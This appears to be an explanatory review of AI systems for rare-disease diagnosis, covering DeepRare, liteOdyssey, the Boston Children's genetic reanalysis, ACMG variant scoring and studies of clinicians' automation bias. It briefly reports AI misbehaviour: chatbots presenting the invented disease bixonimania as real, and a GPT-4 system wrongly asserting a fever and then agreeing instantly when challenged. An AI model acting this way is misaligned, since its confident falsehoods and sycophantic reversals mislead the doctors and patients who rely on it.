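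DeepRare also relies heavily on its case bank. On RAMEDIS, GPT-4o alone ranked the right disease first in 35% of cases. Adding only the case search raised this to 70%, whereas adding only the other tools and the self-check raised it to 37%. The team had removed exact duplicates of the test cases from the bank, but very similar cases remained. For 153 Xinhua patients whose diseases didn't appear in the bank, DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 37% of cases, compared with 58% for the whole Xinhua collection. These patients were also harder to diagnose without the bank, since DeepSeek-V3 alone was right in 26% of their cases, compared with 42% for the whole collection. Still, 37% is the more realistic expectation for a disease so rare that the bank holds no earlier case.

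### Adding DNA

Genetic data greatly improved DeepRare's results. For 168 Xinhua patients with exome data, its top-1 recall rose from 39.9% on findings alone to 69.1% with the exome, compared with 55.9% for Exomiser. For 162 patients at a children's hospital in Hunan, it rose from 33.3% to 63.6%, compared with 58.0% for Exomiser. DeepRare's lead over Exomiser was about 22 patients at Xinhua but only nine in Hunan, and the Hunan lead is small enough to be chance.

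Since Exomiser is one of DeepRare's own tools, these tests measure what a language model adds to Exomiser's ranking. The choice of patients also favoured both programs, because genetic testing had confirmed every diagnosis and the harmful variant was presumably in the data. Many patients get no answer from exome sequencing. For them, a system that must always name a rare disease would return five wrong suggestions unless their clinical findings alone pointed to the right one.

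### The comparison with five specialists

Zhao and colleagues also compared DeepRare with five physicians, each with at least ten years of experience in rare diseases. They started with 200 Xinhua cases and dropped those the physicians considered too poorly described, leaving 163. The physicians could use search engines and reference works but no AI tools, and could list up to five diagnoses per case. DeepRare named the right disease first in 64.4% of cases, compared with an average of 54.6% for the physicians. It included the right disease in its top five in 78.5% of cases, compared with 65.6% for the physicians.

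According to the main text, DeepRare and the physicians worked only from HPO terms taken from the outpatient notes, although a figure caption describes the input as free text. Patients in the Xinhua collection had four such terms on average. A specialist would normally examine the patient, ask about the family and order tests, so the study compares how well each side interprets a very short description. The physicians could list fewer than five diseases when they felt confident, which may have lowered their top-five score but not their first-choice score. DeepRare's lead on first choices is therefore the more informative result, and it is most relevant to specialists who have to judge a case from a brief referral letter.

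### How DeepRare goes wrong

Three specialists reviewed 200 cases in which DeepRare had failed to put the right disease in its top five. In 41% of them, its reasoning was logical but weighted the findings wrongly. For example, it sometimes put too much weight on antinuclear antibodies, which occur in many conditions, and too little on a very low alkaline phosphatase level, which points strongly to one disease. In another 38.5%, it named a disease that closely resembles the right one, such as Cornelia de Lange syndrome instead of a disorder of the CTCF gene. In a further 15.5%, it named a disease with a related cause.

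Factual errors caused 2.5% of the failures, and misused evidence caused another 2.5%. A doctor who reviewed DeepRare's answer by checking its facts and references would catch about one in 20 of these failures. To catch most of the others, the doctor would have to weigh the findings again or know which similar diseases to consider, which takes the kind of expertise that a non-specialist turns to DeepRare for.

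### Matching programs and specialised models

A language model without tools is not clearly better than the older programs that match HPO terms. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* compared seven language models, including three specialised for medicine, with Exomiser on 5,213 published cases. Using only the patients' findings, without DNA, Exomiser ranked the right disease first in 35.5% of cases, compared with 23.6% for the best language model.

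In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the better language models beat the matching programs PhenoBrain and PubCaseFinder on average, although the researchers used Exomiser only in the tests with DNA. But on the DDD collection, the largest of the eight, PhenoBrain had the right disease in its top five in 63% of cases, compared with 57% for DeepRare with its default model. A hospital that already uses a matching program would probably gain more by adding a language model to it, as DeepRare does with Exomiser, than by replacing it.

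Zhao and colleagues also tested two models trained for medicine. Baichuan-14B and MMedS-Llama 3 averaged 23% and 19% top-1 recall, below the 27% of DeepSeek-V3 without tools. They have 14 and 8 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3, so their small size may explain the result better than their medical training does.

The results of RareSeek-R1, Yang and colleagues' specialised model, are better evidence for medical training, but only on full hospital records, some of which may reveal the diagnosis. On HPO terms alone, RareSeek-R1 had a top-1 recall of 19%, and DeepRare had a higher recall in all three hospital collections in the table. The patients and extraction methods were different, however, so only a test on the same patients could show which system is better.

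### Patients other doctors could not diagnose

The results are much worse for patients whom several doctors have already failed to diagnose. *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network* (Shyr, Cassini and colleagues, 2025) tested two models on 90 patients from the American network's Vanderbilt site. For half of the patients, more than 7.6 years passed between their first symptoms and the end of the network's evaluation. Each model received the clinical summary the network prepares at intake and produced one list of genetic diseases and another of non-genetic ones. Two physicians scored the lists without knowing which model had produced them.

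The August 2024 version of GPT-4o listed the exact diagnosis for 12 of the 90 patients (13.3%), and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so for nine (10.0%). The network's doctors had diagnosed five patients (5.6%) through clinical review. The models' figures count a correct diagnosis anywhere on the list, which is a looser standard than top-1 recall. Including answers that named the right condition but the wrong genetic subtype raises the figures to 23.3% for GPT-4o and 16.7% for Llama.

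Shyr and colleagues report that GPT-4o did significantly better than clinical review. But their statistical test treated clinical review's 5.6% success rate as exact when it is based on only five patients, so the evidence is weaker than it appears. The network eventually diagnosed all 90 patients, presumably most of the others through further tests such as sequencing, so the 5.6% doesn't measure how well its doctors do with all the methods available to them. GPT-4o's list took five seconds and cost three cents, so even a 13% success rate could make it worth reading.

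### What newer models changed

Several of the same researchers have since repeated the exercise with models from 2026. *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (Nguyen, Gray and colleagues, 2026) describes liteOdyssey, a system in which a general-purpose model follows a written diagnostic procedure. The procedure covers how to interpret the findings, which databases to consult, how to argue for and against each disease, and when to search again.

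Experts wrote the first version of the procedure. GPT-5.4 then applied it to 50 published cases. Claude Opus 4.6 looked for the step where each failure began and proposed a correction, and a clinical expert decided whether to accept it. The team went through 42 rounds and changed the system in 17 of them. This way, clinicians oversee the method and do not have to approve each answer. Because the procedure is in plain language, another doctor can read it and object to a rule.

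On 1,243 published cases, GPT-5.4 ranked the right disease first in 26.5% when it worked from memory and in 59.3% when it used liteOdyssey. The gain was about as large for cases that were not used to write the procedure. On LIRICAL, the one collection used to test both liteOdyssey and DeepRare, liteOdyssey reached 58.6% without a case bank, slightly above DeepRare. Much smaller models gained too. Qwen3.6-35B, an open model that uses 3 billion of its parameters at a time, came within about 2 percentage points of GPT-5.4 on the larger of the two collections but fell well short on LIRICAL.

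For 515 patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, the team added steps to the procedure and used GPT-5.3, which they could run on a secure system. From memory, GPT-5.3 had a top-1 recall of 16.7% and a top-5 recall of 25.6%. With liteOdyssey, these rose to 20.4% and 31.8%. Because a program did this scoring, physicians also reviewed a sample of 120 cases without knowing which system had produced each answer. Extrapolated to all 515 patients, the physicians' scores suggest that GPT-5.3 listed the exact diagnosis for 26.6% from memory and 31.8% with liteOdyssey.

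Physicians had used the same scale to arrive at GPT-4o's 13.3%. Newer models therefore seem to have roughly doubled the success rate on such patients even without extra tools, though the two groups of patients differ and the 2025 study was small. GPT-5.3 with liteOdyssey still failed to list the exact diagnosis for about two thirds of the patients.

### Why the results differ so much

The choice of cases probably explains most of the gap. The Undiagnosed Diseases Network rarely sees anyone whose disease a well-read specialist would have recognised. Published cases tend to be easier to recognise, and Zhao and colleagues describe them as typical, well documented and relatively easy. The gap also appears when nearly the same model is tested on both kinds of case. Without tools, GPT-4o had the right disease in its top five for 49% of the LIRICAL cases, but it listed the exact diagnosis for only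 13% of the network's patients.

The description of the patient also matters. Whoever writes a case report already knows the diagnosis, and so tends to include the findings that fit and omit those that turned out to be irrelevant. The network's intake summary is written before anyone knows the diagnosis, so its writer can't tell which findings matter. The specialist comparison also excluded cases with too little information, which a clinic can't do with its patients.

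Testing a language model on published cases also risks benchmark leakage, because the model's training text may include the same case reports. The model can then recognise a case from its training. Removing duplicates from a case bank, as Zhao and colleagues did, does not change what the model learned in training. A system that searches PubMed could also find the original report of the test patient during the test.

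Nguyen and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. Their system raised top-1 recall by 33 percentage points on published cases but by only 4 points on the network's private records. Recall rose most, from 10.7% to 60.7%, for diseases the researchers couldn't link to Orphanet. Many of these diseases were probably described only recently, so PubMed may hold only a few papers on each, and one of those could be the report of the test patient. But atypical patients could produce the same pattern, since looking up a disease helps less when the patient doesn't resemble the published description.

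Leakage can't be the whole explanation. Xinhua's outpatient records were private, yet DeepSeek-V3 on its own ranked the right disease first for 42% of those patients. This equalled its result on HMS and was higher than its results on the other public collections. Many of the Xinhua patients may have had diseases that a specialist centre sees regularly, as the 975 cases covered only 314 diseases.

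All the accuracy figures so far come from patients whose diagnosis was already known when the system was given their case. A prospective study would follow new patients and record whether the system changed their diagnosis, treatment or waiting time. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* includes a prospective part and also examines how the models' answers affect physicians. BMJ's *Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) comments that DeepRare's effect on patients has yet to be proven. Nguyen and colleagues call for prospective studies of liteOdyssey's safety, cost and effect on patients.

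### Deciding whom to test

Every patient in these accuracy tests had a rare disease, but most patients in an ordinary clinic don't. A hypothetical clinic might run DeepRare on 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have a rare disease. At the top-5 recall of 78.5% from the specialist comparison, about 16 of the 1,000 lists would contain the right answer. Of the other 984, about 4 would be for patients whose rare disease the system missed, and 980 would be for patients without a rare disease. Those 980 lists would still name rare diseases, with reasons and references.

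Nothing on the lists reliably separates the 16 from the 984. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that DeepRare is mainly for patients whose doctors already suspect a rare disease. *A Versatile AI Agent for Rare Disease Diagnosis and Risk Gene Prioritization* (2026) reports that even advanced models for diagnosing rare diseases can't tell them from common ones. This would be a serious problem for a system such as RESCUE, in which language-model agents search a hospital's entire electronic records for possible rare-disease patients (Liu, Geltzeiler and colleagues, *RESCUE*, 2026).

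Screening patients first can help a great deal. Zhao and colleagues trained a separate program to flag patients whose findings suggest a rare disease, and tested it on 1,227 patients with rare diseases and 4,825 people who had common diseases or were healthy. It flagged 86% of the patients with rare diseases and about 4% of the others (calculated from their results). DeepSeek-V3 flagged 91% of the patients with rare diseases, but also about 63% of the others. The table shows what these rates would mean for the 1,000 clinic patients if top-5 recall stayed at 78.5%.

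| Who gets a list of rare diseases | Lists | Lists with the right answer | Lists without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every patient | 1,000 | 16 | 984 |
| Patients flagged by DeepSeek-V3 | 633 | 14 | 619 |
| Patients flagged by the screening program | 58 | 14 | 44 |

The screening program removes more than 900 useless lists but also about two correct ones. The benefit would probably be smaller in real clinics, where patients have symptoms and are harder to rule out than healthy people. The 78.5% figure also comes from a specialist hospital. At the 31.8% top-5 recall that liteOdyssey achieved on the network's patients, only about six of the original 1,000 lists would contain the right answer.

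The lists cost little to produce, but the tests that follow can be expensive and misleading. Suppose the clinic tested all 1,000 patients for the first disease on their list, using a test that detects every true case but is also positive for 1% of people without the disease. The right disease is listed first for 64.4% of the 20 patients with a rare disease, so about 13 people would test positive correctly and about 10 by mistake. If the clinic tested only the 58 patients that the screening program flagged, it would find about 11 true cases and expect less than one false positive. A doctor can get much of the same benefit by reserving both the search and the tests for patients with a separate reason for suspicion, such as disease in several organ systems or a family history. The system would list five rare diseases for anyone, so a disease's appearance on the list is not such a reason.

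## Confirming or rejecting a suggested diagnosis

A system such as DeepRare produces a list of candidate diseases, and someone must then find out whether the patient has any of them. In June 2026, *NEJM AI* published a study that followed AI suggestions through to confirmed diagnoses. Researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard University and OpenAI used OpenAI's o3 Deep Research for reanalysis, which means re-examining an undiagnosed patient's stored genetic data in light of newer knowledge. o3 Deep Research is a 2025 model that searches the literature and reasons in steps before it answers, and newer models have since surpassed it.

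### From the case file to the family

In OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026), the team prepared a packet for each patient without identifying details. It listed the patient's findings as HPO terms, along with age, gender and sometimes a doctor's notes. It also included a table giving each variant's rarity, its predicted effect on the protein, the reliability of the reading in each family member, and its class in ClinVar, a public database of variant classifications. Most packets included data from the child and both parents.

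People had already done a lot of work before the model received any data. In OpenAI's recorded discussion *How AI Helps Solve Medical Mysteries at Boston Children's Hospital* (2026), Alan Beggs, director of the hospital's Manton Center for Orphan Disease Research, explains that a genome first yields a table of perhaps 500,000 rows, one for each genetic change. An analyst filters out changes that are common in the population, leaving up to 10,000 variants in perhaps 500 to 1,000 genes. If the analyst removes the harmful variant by mistake, the model has little chance of finding it.

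The model then had to propose the most plausible genetic explanation and justify it by connecting the patient's findings, the inheritance pattern, the variant and the literature. The prompt included warnings about mistakes that human analysts also make, such as trusting a variant that the sequencing machine had read only a few times. According to Beggs, the model usually named two to six possibilities per case, and sometimes none was right.

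At least two team members reviewed each candidate and settled disagreements by consensus. They classified the variant under the ACMG/AMP rules, which clinical laboratories also use. A finding counted as a diagnosis only if the reviewers classified the variant as pathogenic (disease-causing) or likely pathogenic, a laboratory certified under the American CLIA standards confirmed it, and the clinical team reported the result to the family.

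The laboratory's confirmation guards against swapped samples and misread DNA. It shows that the patient carries the variant, but not that the variant causes the illness. To judge whether it does, the reviewers rely on the variant's classification and sometimes on tests for the disease itself, such as an enzyme activity test or a muscle biopsy.

### Adding up the evidence for a variant

In 2015, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) and the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP) published their rules for classifying genetic variants. The news site TechInformed lists the five classes in its report on the Boston study: pathogenic, likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign. The rules give each piece of evidence a weight, from supporting to very strong, and set out which combinations are enough for each class.

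Geneticists later turned the weights into points. Supporting evidence that a variant causes disease adds 1 point, moderate evidence 2, strong evidence 4 and very strong evidence 8, while evidence that it is harmless subtracts points. A variant needs at least 6 points to be classified as likely pathogenic and at least 10 to be classified as pathogenic. A variant with 0 to 5 points is classified as being of uncertain significance.

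The points correspond to probabilities. The calculation assumes that a variant under review has a 10% chance of being harmful before anyone looks at the evidence, which is odds of 1 to 9. Each point multiplies those odds by about 2.08:

odds = (1/9) × 2.08^points

With 6 points, the odds are about 81/9, or 9 to 1, which is a probability of 90%.

In a hypothetical case, a baby has the prolonged seizures typical of Dravet syndrome. Sequencing finds a variant that changes one amino acid in the protein made from SCN1A, the gene responsible for most cases of the disease.

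| Evidence | Points | Total | Probability that the variant is harmful | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The variant is absent from large population databases | 1 | 1 | 19% | Uncertain significance |
| Prediction programs agree that it damages the protein | 1 | 2 | 32% | Uncertain significance |
| Tests show that neither parent carries it | 4 | 6 | 90% | Likely pathogenic |
| A published experiment shows that it disrupts the protein | 4 | 10 | 99% | Pathogenic |

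Testing the parents makes the largest difference here. Without their DNA, the variant has only 2 points from the first two pieces of evidence, however convincing an AI system's explanation is. Even with a "likely pathogenic" classification, about one in ten variants with exactly 6 points would turn out to be harmless if the assumptions hold.

Classifying the variant includes checking the references, because the published experiment adds as many points as the test of the parents. If a model cites an experiment that doesn't exist or that concerned a different variant, a reviewer who accepts the citation could move the baby's variant from 2 points to 6 without any new information about the baby.

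A pathogenic variant may be unrelated to the patient's symptoms. Beggs recalls a sick child whose DNA contained a variant that raises the risk of breast cancer. The child's mother also carried it, and it explained why several of her relatives had developed the disease, but it was an incidental finding in the child. Inheritance can also rule out a candidate. Many rare diseases appear only when both copies of a gene are damaged, so a patient with a single pathogenic variant in such a gene is usually a carrier who doesn't have the disease.

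### Results on solved cases

The team first tested the procedure on patients whose diagnosis was known. The model identified the correct gene and variant in both of two runs for 48 of the 51 cases in a mixed group (94%). It gave the correct diagnosis in both runs for 45 of 57 neuromuscular cases (79%). In 15 cases from long-read sequencing, which reads longer stretches of DNA at a time, the model identified the correct gene in all 15 but both disease-causing copies of the gene in only 12.

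These figures probably overstate how well the procedure would work for other patients whose diagnosis can be found, because the team used the solved cases to improve its prompts. Suyash Shringarpure, a co-author who works at OpenAI, says the share of correct answers rose to 80 or 90% as the team corrected one kind of mistake after another. A fair test would need solved cases that the team had not used to improve the prompts.

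The recorded diagnosis can also be incomplete. *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the model eventually got 19 of 20 known cases right in one early trial. Catherine Brownstein, the Manton Center's scientific director for gene discovery, found that in the remaining case the model had flagged a second diagnosis that clinicians had missed. When the model disagrees with an established diagnosis, a reviewer should therefore check both diagnoses.

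The model also gave each answer a confidence score. Its minimum scores averaged 85.6 for cases it consistently got right and 42.1 for those it got wrong or couldn't solve. The gap is wide enough to help reviewers decide which candidates to examine first. OpenAI cautions that the scores are not calibrated probabilities, so a score of 85 doesn't mean an 85% chance of being right.

### Eighteen diagnoses in 376 unsolved cases

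The unsolved cases came from four groups of patients, and OpenAI gives the results for each.

| Group | Diagnoses | Cases | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early psychosis | 2 | 15 | 13.3% |
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 10 | 100 | 10.0% |
| Neuromuscular disease | 4 | 61 | 6.6% |
| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 2 | 200 | 1.0% |
| All groups | 18 | 376 | 4.8% |

The overall yield depends heavily on the 200 sudden deaths, many of which may not have had a single-gene cause. Without them, the yield is 16 in 176, or 9.1%. The psychosis group has the highest yield, but with only two diagnoses in 15 patients, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 40%.

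Doctors elsewhere had already made seven of the 18 diagnoses, but the record the Boston team reviewed didn't include them. These seven cases are good evidence that the model's suggestions were correct, since other people had reached the same diagnoses without it. They are weaker evidence that the model helped patients, because some of the patients may already have known their diagnosis. The other 11 diagnoses amount to 2.9% of the 376 cases.

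Some of the 18 diagnoses were also easy to find once somebody looked. In several cases, public databases already listed the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. Brownstein describes some of the diagnoses as obvious once researchers had linked the gene to the disease, which happened after the patient's case first arrived. Beggs says the team had last looked at many of the cases years earlier. A simple program that compared the stored variants with ClinVar every few months might have found some of the same diagnoses. The study did not compare the model with such a program, so it can't show how many of the diagnoses needed a language model.

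OpenAI notes that many of the cases had already been through several analysis programs and specialist discussions, and that similar reanalysis studies report single-digit gains in heavily reviewed cases. A yield of 4.8% therefore seems worthwhile but not unusual.

### A deletion missing from the table

In one of the psychosis cases, the model proposed a genetic change that the variant table didn't list. The patient had heart, immune, developmental and psychiatric problems, and the table contained a run of low-quality readings on chromosome 22 that an analyst might have dismissed as noise. The model linked the symptoms to these readings and suggested a 22q11.2 deletion (the loss of a small piece of one copy of the chromosome), which causes DiGeorge syndrome. Follow-up genome sequencing confirmed the deletion.

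The inference was useful because it drew on the patient's symptoms to interpret data that otherwise just looked poor in quality. But the 22q11.2 deletion is well known, and a chromosomal microarray, a long-established test for missing or extra pieces of DNA, normally detects it. The patient may never have had that test, or the result may not have reached the research file. The team didn't systematically evaluate the model on deletions and other structural changes, so this one success doesn't show that the model can find them reliably.

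The model also departed from its instructions in a few other cases. The prompt asked for one gene, but for one patient the model named two, LAMA2 and FOXP1, which together helped explain muscle and developmental problems. For another patient, it proposed a combined effect of TTN and SRPK3. Reviewers need to consider such answers carefully, because a second gene can explain almost any finding that the first does not.

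### Kyra's diagnosis

When Kyra was nine, her mother noticed that she no longer got as low in her stances in karate class. She also slowed down at soccer practice and stayed on her toes when she walked and ran. By 13 she used a wheelchair and depended on a ventilator. Her condition later stabilised, but no specialist could name the disease.

The reanalysis linked her weakness to a variant in the gene HSPB8, and she received a diagnosis of myofibrillar myopathy, in which abnormal protein structures build up in the muscle fibres. A genetic counsellor called her about a week before her 28th birthday. ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026) cites the charity CureMFM13's count of only 60 published cases.

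Her case also required reviewers to judge how closely a patient must resemble published cases. OpenAI lists HSPB8 among the genes whose variants in this group did not perfectly match their best-known disorder, and says that more cases and laboratory work are needed to test whether the gene causes a wider range of illness than doctors had recognised. A reviewer who insisted on a textbook match would have rejected such a candidate, while one who accepted any partial match would approve many wrong ones.

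The disease has no cure, but Kyra told ABC News that the diagnosis had brought clarity and closure. She considers AI a useful tool for researchers in cases as complicated as hers, but wants people to be very cautious with it.

### False leads and reviewers' time

The study counted the suggestions that became diagnoses, but it didn't measure the work that the other suggestions caused. It also didn't measure time saved, cost or changes in the patients' care. Spichak reports that the hospital plans to study these questions next.

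At Beggs's figure of two to six candidates per case, 376 cases would produce roughly 750 to 2,250 candidates, or 40 to 125 for every confirmed diagnosis. If two reviewers each spent half an hour on every candidate, they would work a combined 40 to 125 hours per diagnosis. The real figure is probably lower, because the reviewers could reject some candidates quickly and used the confidence scores to decide where to look. But Brownstein describes spending several hours on a single variant before finding that it can't be the cause.

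ABC News reports that the model helped specialists sift the information in about six to ten minutes per case. At that rate, all 376 cases would take roughly 40 to 60 hours, which may well be less time than the human review takes. A faster model would save little more time unless it also produced fewer false leads.

For comparison, the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario uses an algorithm called ThinkRare to identify children who may need genetic testing. Spichak reports 21 diagnoses and a 70% success rate so far. If that rate is the share of tested children who received a diagnosis, about 30 children were tested. ThinkRare looks for patients whom nobody has yet investigated, so its results aren't directly comparable with Boston's. Still, a hospital could use ThinkRare's numbers to plan its staffing, which it can't yet do with Boston's.

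The workload will grow if hospitals repeat the search automatically. Shringarpure hopes a model could recheck a case whenever a relevant paper appears and alert a researcher only when its confidence is high. The Manton Center has about 2,000 families without a diagnosis. If one run produced two to six candidates for each family, the total would be 4,000 to 12,000. Later runs would add more unless the program suppressed candidates that reviewers had already rejected.

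The procedure also has no check on wrong rejections. A laboratory tests only the candidates that reviewers accept, which should expose many wrong acceptances. The reviewers could see the model's confidence scores, so they may have given too little attention to correct answers with low scores. The study can't show how many diagnoses they missed this way.

### OpenAI's part in the study

OpenAI supplied the model, supported the research and employs one of the co-authors. The hospital is also an OpenAI customer. Much of the public detail about the study comes from OpenAI's website. The OpenAI Foundation has funded the next stage with a grant that OpenAI says is separate from the company's support for the study.

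Certified laboratories confirmed the 18 diagnoses, so this matters more for choosing what to measure and how to describe it. OpenAI's *Boston Children's uses AI to unlock new diagnoses*, a customer story from May 2026, credits its technology with helping to diagnose more than 40 rare conditions at the hospital. The paper, published three weeks later, reports 18. The larger number may include other projects, but it is not the result of the published study. OpenAI is more careful in its account of the paper, where it says that the research is not evidence that patients, clinicians or customers should use its models for diagnosis.

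Independent hospitals would need to repeat the work, ideally on new patients and with a comparison group that receives ordinary reanalysis. They would also have to decide which model to test, because o3 Deep Research is already out of date.

### Checking the cited literature

Anyone who uses a system that cites its sources must judge arguments that rest partly on published papers, as reviewers in Boston did. *Evidence Aggregator* (Twede, Conard and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that gathers the literature on possible links between genes and diseases, which should leave analysts more time for unsolved cases. But someone still has to check that each important paper supports the diagnosis.

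For a doctor, the easiest check is to confirm that a cited paper exists by searching for its exact title in PubMed or following its DOI, the permanent identifier that most journals give an article. The title, authors and journal should all match the citation, because a model can attach a real author's name to an invented title, or a real link to the wrong paper. Specialists judged 95.4% of DeepRare's references reliable and relevant. At that rate, if errors occur independently, an answer with ten references has about a 38% chance of containing at least one that is unreliable or irrelevant.

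Next, the reviewer has to open the paper, find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim. The model's summary may present a proposed link between a gene and a disease as proven. In variant classification, the reviewer has to find the exact variant in the paper, since an experiment on one variant provides little evidence about another in the same gene. Abstracts often don't specify the variant.

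A paper can be quoted correctly and still not apply to the patient. The reported patients may have fallen ill as newborns while this one fell ill at 40, or they may have had two damaged copies of the gene while this one has only one. The doctor should also check for typical findings that this patient lacks, because a model's argument for a diagnosis tends to list the findings that fit and often leaves out those that are missing.

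Finally, the journal may have retracted the paper. PubMed marks retracted articles, and the Retraction Watch database lists them by title and author. A model may repeat a finding from its training data without having been given the retraction notice. Later papers can also repeat the result without mentioning the retraction, so the doctor may have to trace an important claim back to the paper that first made it.

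A program can confirm that a paper exists and hasn't been retracted, and could do so for every reference before the doctor sees the answer. The other two checks require understanding both the paper and the patient. A reviewer with little time should start with the references on which the diagnosis depends, such as a paper reporting the experiment that would move a variant from uncertain to likely pathogenic.

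### Bixonimania, an invented disease

In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease to see whether language models would accept it. She called it bixonimania and described it as sore, reddened eyelids caused by blue light from screens. *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper To Vima, reports that two preprints (papers that no journal has reviewed) about it appeared online in April and May 2024.

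She made the fraud easy to spot. The lead author didn't exist, and his photograph came from an AI program. The papers referred to nonexistent universities and thanked the USS Enterprise from *Star Trek* for funding. She also chose a name that should have alerted any doctor, because "mania" is a psychiatric term and makes no sense for an eye condition.

Within weeks, chatbots presented bixonimania as real. Microsoft's Bing Copilot described it as a fairly rare condition on 13 April 2024, and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light and recommended seeing an eye specialist. According to Smithsonian Magazine, ChatGPT could suggest the disease to someone who described only itchy eyes and pink eyelids. This is closer to a real search for a diagnosis than asking whether bixonimania exists, because the user has no suspicious word to look up beforehand.

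Some researchers also repeated the invention by citing the preprints, and the medical journal *Cureus* published, and later retracted, a study that referred to bixonimania. Before the retraction, a doctor who insisted on a journal article rather than a preprint could have found one. Checking Orphanet or OMIM would have been better, although neither would list a genuine disease that researchers had described only a month earlier.

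The chatbots of 2024 are obsolete, but at least one later version still made the mistake. When the journal *Nature* asked ChatGPT about bixonimania, the answer was that it "is probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label". A few days later, the answer was that the disease was real, according to Futurism. OpenAI replied that its models had become better at giving accurate medical information. Repeating a question can expose such inconsistency, and the Boston team ran its solved cases twice. But a model that has thoroughly learned a false claim will give the same wrong answer both times.

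One invented disease can't show how often such errors occur, and few people have reason to plant a fake rare disease. Distorted claims about real diseases and treatments are a more likely danger, because someone may profit from them. To Vima also reports that Mahmud Omar, of Harvard Medical School, thinks language models are more likely to accept false information when it looks like a medical study than when it looks like a social media post. A system that reads only scientific papers avoids much of the nonsense online, but it may more readily accept the false claims those papers contain.

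### When to stop

Some suggestions pass all these checks but still shouldn't become diagnoses, sometimes because no available test can confirm or rule them out. One of the Boston cases was an old file of a patient with vitiligo (a loss of skin pigment), a serious heart defect and high blood pressure in the lungs. The model proposed a small deletion in the gene S1PR1. Brownstein was sceptical until she saw that the model had found a paper from about 2000 that suggested a role for the gene in vitiligo, and several others that together suggested a possible mechanism.

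The argument was good enough to start a research project, but the team did not count the case among its 18 diagnoses. OpenAI explains how the deletion might cause the vitiligo, but not the heart defect or the high blood pressure, and says the idea needs laboratory experiments. The ACMG/AMP rules advise against basing clinical decisions on a variant of uncertain significance. The doctor can tell the patient that the cause is still unknown, test relatives if that would add evidence, and record the candidate with a date to review it.

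A doctor should also pause before confirming a diagnosis if a treatable alternative has not been ruled out. Atypical haemolytic uraemic syndrome can look much like thrombotic thrombocytopenic purpura, and like the kidney damage that follows infection with certain strains of *E. coli*. An AI system may rank the atypical syndrome first and support it with excellent references. But untreated thrombotic thrombocytopenic purpura can kill within days. A blood test for the enzyme ADAMTS13 can usually identify it, while a genetic result often takes weeks. The doctor needs to take the blood sample at once and may have to begin treatment before the result arrives. An AI system orders its list by how well each disease fits, so an urgent, treatable disease that is slightly less likely may need testing before the one at the top.

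The evidence may also be a single case report. Everyone carries some variants that neither parent has, as Brownstein points out, and most are harmless. If one published patient has a new variant in a gene and an unusual illness, the two may have occurred together by chance. Orphanet doesn't list a disease based on only one patient, and a doctor could reasonably be as strict before telling a family that the search is over.

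Several references in an AI system's answer may all describe the same patient. For example, a case report, a review that summarises it and a database entry based on the review can look like three separate sources. The doctor therefore has to check how many patients the references describe. If there is only one, the diagnosis can remain a possibility, and the team can ask the doctors who wrote the case report whether they have seen other patients with the illness.

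## Keeping the doctor's judgement independent of the AI

A doctor using a diagnostic system in an ordinary clinic usually lacks the safeguards that the reviewers in Boston had: written rules, a second reader and an outside laboratory that could prove them wrong. She can catch a wrong suggestion only if she has formed a view of the case independently of the system.

### How a review fails

Doctors can lose their independent view through anchoring, in which the first answer people see sways their later judgement towards it. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by Columbia University's biomedical informatics department (DBMI), describes a study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. Nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its answers in plain language. People who saw the AI's suggestion before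 forming their own view deferred to it more. Physicians did too, especially when the suggestion came with an explanation written by a language model.

According to AHRQ, clinicians may search less thoroughly for uncommon diagnoses once a plausible one is available, which is a particular problem when the patient has a rare disease. AHRQ says they may also examine an AI's answer less closely when it matches what they already suspected.

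Lack of time makes all of this worse, because people rely too heavily on automation mostly when they are busy. Hospitals often introduce AI tools to save time, but a doctor who checks every answer thoroughly saves less of it.

The doctor may also be unable to see what an answer is based on, and a written explanation helps only if she knows enough to test it. In the skin study, explanations from a language model raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Experienced physicians stayed about as accurate when the advice was bad, while medical students deferred to it more. Orson Xu, who led the study, suggests that experts test an explanation against what they know, while less experienced users may treat it as evidence in itself. A family doctor reading about a disease she has never seen may respond more like the students than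 the experienced physicians.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) defines cognitive deference as giving an AI's recommendation more weight than one's own assessment. Deference can be appropriate, depending on how good the recommendation is and what reasons the clinician has for accepting it.

Finally, the doctor may assume that the AI has already done the checking. DeepRare could easily give that impression, because it confirms that its links open and reviews its own candidate diagnoses. But an AI can also get simple facts wrong. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) describe a customised version of GPT-4 that attributed a fever to a patient whose temperature was 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), below the usual threshold. One physician objected, and the system agreed at once.

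### A trial with planted errors

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues in Lahore measured the effect of wrong AI advice on doctors' reasoning. Their randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. Half could see the original advice. For the other half, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the advice on three of the cases.

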